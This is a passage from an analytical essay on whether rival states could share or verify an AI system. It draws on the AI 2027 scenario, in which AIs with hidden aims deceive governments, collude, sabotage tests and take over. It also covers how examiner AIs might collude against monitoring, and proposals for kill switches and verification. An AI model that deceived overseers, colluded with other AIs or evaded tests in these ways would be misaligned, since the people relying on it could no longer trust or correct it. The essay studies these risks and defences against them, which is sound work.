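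The keys protect the weights only while the weights are encrypted. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model, so a country that hosts the machines might copy the weights. The hardware protections described earlier could make this harder. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies defeat such protections with an insider's help. They take a model's weights from 25 servers in 100-gigabyte pieces in under two hours.

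The countries also can't use the keys to learn anything about the model. If its builder trained a hidden loyalty into it before the countries divided the key, the countries would be guarding a disloyal AI. They might also approve a harmful change because they didn't understand it. And the builder could still develop another, stronger system that the keys didn't control.

### Consensus-1

Rivals might try to avoid a biased builder by having AIs from both countries design the shared system. This happens in *AI 2027*, which describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. A shared AI called Consensus-1 appears in both of the story's endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

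In the race ending, the most advanced American and Chinese AIs have harmful aims that people have failed to detect. They secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each convinces its own country that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them, programmed with the goal that both countries flourish. The two AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors oversee the replacement. But Consensus-1 serves the aims of the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

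In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that its AI has been lying and shuts it down. It then builds a series of more transparent models, leading to Safer-4, a superintelligence loyal to its American overseers. Safer-4 suspects that the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be loyal to China. American diplomats offer to prove this if Beijing hands over DeepCent-2's weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4, which the Chinese have their own older models build and run. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans point out that it could have sabotaged the tests, since it may have been running security in China's data centres.

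DeepCent-2 then secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China and asks for a share of the resources in space. The AIs make a bargain and write a decoy treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want. They design Consensus-1 and chips that can run nothing else. This system enforces the treaty and, secretly, the bargain. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and a world government under obvious American control follows.

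| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs Consensus-1? | American and Chinese AIs that both have harmful hidden aims | An AI loyal to its American overseers and a Chinese AI with hidden aims |
| Why do the governments agree? | They want to end the arms race, and the AIs propose a deal with monitoring | They want to avoid war, the public favours a deal, and the AIs make a strong case that monitoring will work |
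| Whom do the AIs deceive? | People in both countries | China's leaders |
| What can the monitors confirm? | The agreed AI has replaced the old ones | The agreed AI is replacing the old ones |

In both endings, monitoring lets each country confirm that the other is installing the agreed model, and in the slowdown ending nobody can retrain the model to change its main purpose. But the deceived humans don't know what that purpose is. Checks on the model's identity and on later changes make their position worse, because the checks protect a system they would want to replace if they understood it.

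The slowdown ending also illustrates Beijing's fear of an AI that obeys Washington. Safer-4 does what its American overseers want, including helping them defeat China.

### Two examiners that might collude

*AI 2027* shows what AIs would need in order to collude: a private way to communicate, something to gain, and a way to hold each other to a bargain. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how likely they are to collude. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 distrust each other, as the two governments do, and the story assumes that the AIs can solve this problem by designing Consensus-1. If real AIs could not verify one another's promises, collusion would be much riskier for them.

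The story also suggests a defence. To expose its deceptive AI, OpenBrain cuts off communication between the copies, isolates versions saved in different weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they cannot coordinate their answers in advance, so they contradict one another when asked more detailed questions. American and Chinese examiners could use the same approach by keeping their AIs apart until both had submitted their findings.

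Suppose each of two AI examiners has an 80% chance of finding a hidden loyalty. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that they would collude to hide it. The chance of missing it rises to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136, or 13.6%.

A third examiner of the same quality would reduce this risk only to about 10.7% if all three might collude. Most of the remaining risk comes from collusion, which more examiners would not necessarily reduce.

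With the payoffs used earlier, a state that initially sees a 50% chance that the AI is compromised would rely on it only if the examiners would miss fewer than one in six compromised systems. It would therefore refuse if it thought the chance of collusion was above one in six, even if honest examiners never made a mistake.

An AI examiner can be tested by planting faults in a model and checking whether the examiner reports them. This would expose an examiner that always hides what it finds, but not one that recognises the test and colludes only when it matters. Older, weaker AIs might be less able to conspire, but they might also be less able to find what a superintelligence was hiding. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain successfully uses weaker models to search its AI's messages for lies, while China gets a reassuring result from its older models that may be false.

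More competition would not necessarily prevent a bargain between AIs. AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. Consensus-1 appears again. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, it limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, leaving the rest for humans to distribute. This scenario is also fiction, but it is a reason not to assume that rival AIs will always expose one another.

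### Kokotajlo's plan for several systems

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now recommend an arrangement without a single shared AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, companies in several countries would reach similar levels of AI ability. Kokotajlo explains in an interview that each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

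Companies would publish how they trained their models, what values they put into them and what was happening in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. A state relying on a model would have far more information about how it was trained than under any arrangement described so far. Publication would also reveal secrets that American companies and officials now try hard to protect. Kokotajlo accepts this because he wants other companies and countries to catch up.

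He thinks the computing side of the agreement is feasible to verify, since about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Independently trained AIs would also monitor one another, and teams of testers would keep trying to defeat these controls.

The plan is meant to make progress reversible so that neither side gains a decisive advantage if the agreement collapses. Each side would have kill switches for the data centres the other built after the agreement, or each would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually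 have software that let either government stop them at any time.

This is a better answer to the Baruch problem than asking one side to disarm first, because each would give the other power over its new data centres. But destroying chips would not erase the research companies had published, so a new race would start from a more advanced position. The kill switches would also become more dangerous as countries came to depend on AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A rival that stopped the machines then could shut down much of the economy, although it would risk retaliation.

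Kokotajlo also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is wrong, the United States could lose some of its lead before Beijing made any commitment.

Having several systems makes it easier for a state to avoid relying on its rival. Suppose a state's own AI becomes worth 3 instead of 2 on the earlier scale, where a sound shared system is worth 4. Relying on the shared system is then worthwhile only if 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* > 3, so the chance of compromise, *p*, must be below 7.1%. The state would demand stronger proof than before, but it would lose less by refusing. It could also use the rival's AI for a second opinion. If an American and a Chinese AI disagreed about a trade agreement, officials would know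 which parts to examine more closely. If the AIs agreed, officials would learn less, because both might have made the same mistake or colluded.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it needs. He reports that its authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. They report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, though he defends it as better than the alternatives he knows of. These odds support Friedman's objection if the plan is read as a forecast, but its authors present it as a recommendation.

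### Who would control one system

One of the main arguments against a single project is that it would concentrate power dangerously. Kokotajlo opposes any monopoly on AI, whether companies or a president control it. MacAskill shares this worry but thinks a coalition of democracies would restrain its members, because each would fear domination by the others. He also wants a temporary monopoly so the developers can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them.

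Kokotajlo would reply that a treaty can slow everyone down without a monopoly. Such a treaty depends on verification, but so does MacAskill's plan, which works only if states can confirm that nobody outside the project is training a model with more than 10^27 operations. If they can, they may also be able to verify an agreement among several developers, which weakens the case for accepting the risks of a monopoly. If they can't, a secret competitor could overtake the joint project.

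Rules inside a single project could still limit abuse. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of executives and government officials controls the AI. All committee members must approve changes to the AI's principles, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI. These rules make it harder for one member to plot against the rest, but they don't protect people outside the committee, which has no Chinese members.

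### Whose values it would serve

The fictional committee also asks whether its AI could balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but it mostly avoids answering. Real governments would need an answer if they had to give one system a set of aims.

Even a promise to weigh interests equally can mean different things. China has about 17% of the world's population and the United States about 4%, so counting people equally would give Chinese interests roughly four times as much weight as American ones. Counting countries equally would give China and the United States the same weight as Singapore. Using MacAskill's voting shares would give the United States 52% of the total weight. There are arguments for each method, but tests of the AI could show only whether it followed the one its owners chose.

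MacAskill's rule against loyalty to any one country would exclude the most obvious bias but leave many disputes unresolved. If Chinese citizens asked a shared AI to help organise a protest for democracy, an American official might consider it impartial to help them, while a Chinese official might see the help as foreign interference. Either official could think the AI was serving the wrong values without suspecting it of a hidden loyalty.

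Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by giving the shared system a narrow job, such as designing vaccines or checking compliance with a treaty. Intelsat's members, for example, could share a satellite network without agreeing on what people should say on the telephone. But a narrow job can still require a lot of power. Consensus-1's official job is to enforce a peace treaty, which it does by controlling most of the advanced chips in both countries.

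Each country could instead have an AI that openly favours its own interests. A Chinese official who knows that an American AI favours the United States can allow for this when reading its advice, just as he would with an American diplomat. Kokotajlo compares publishing an AI's values to listing the ingredients on food. This arrangement would not help citizens whose government gave them a biased AI and blocked the others, but it would not require the whole world to accept one set of values.

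Owners of a single system could also arrange to revise their agreement later. MacAskill would replace his initial treaty within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat similarly replaced its initial agreement with a permanent one that reduced American control. In the slowdown ending, enforcing Consensus-1's treaty takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it, so the two governments could not change the AI's purpose even if both came to regret the treaty.
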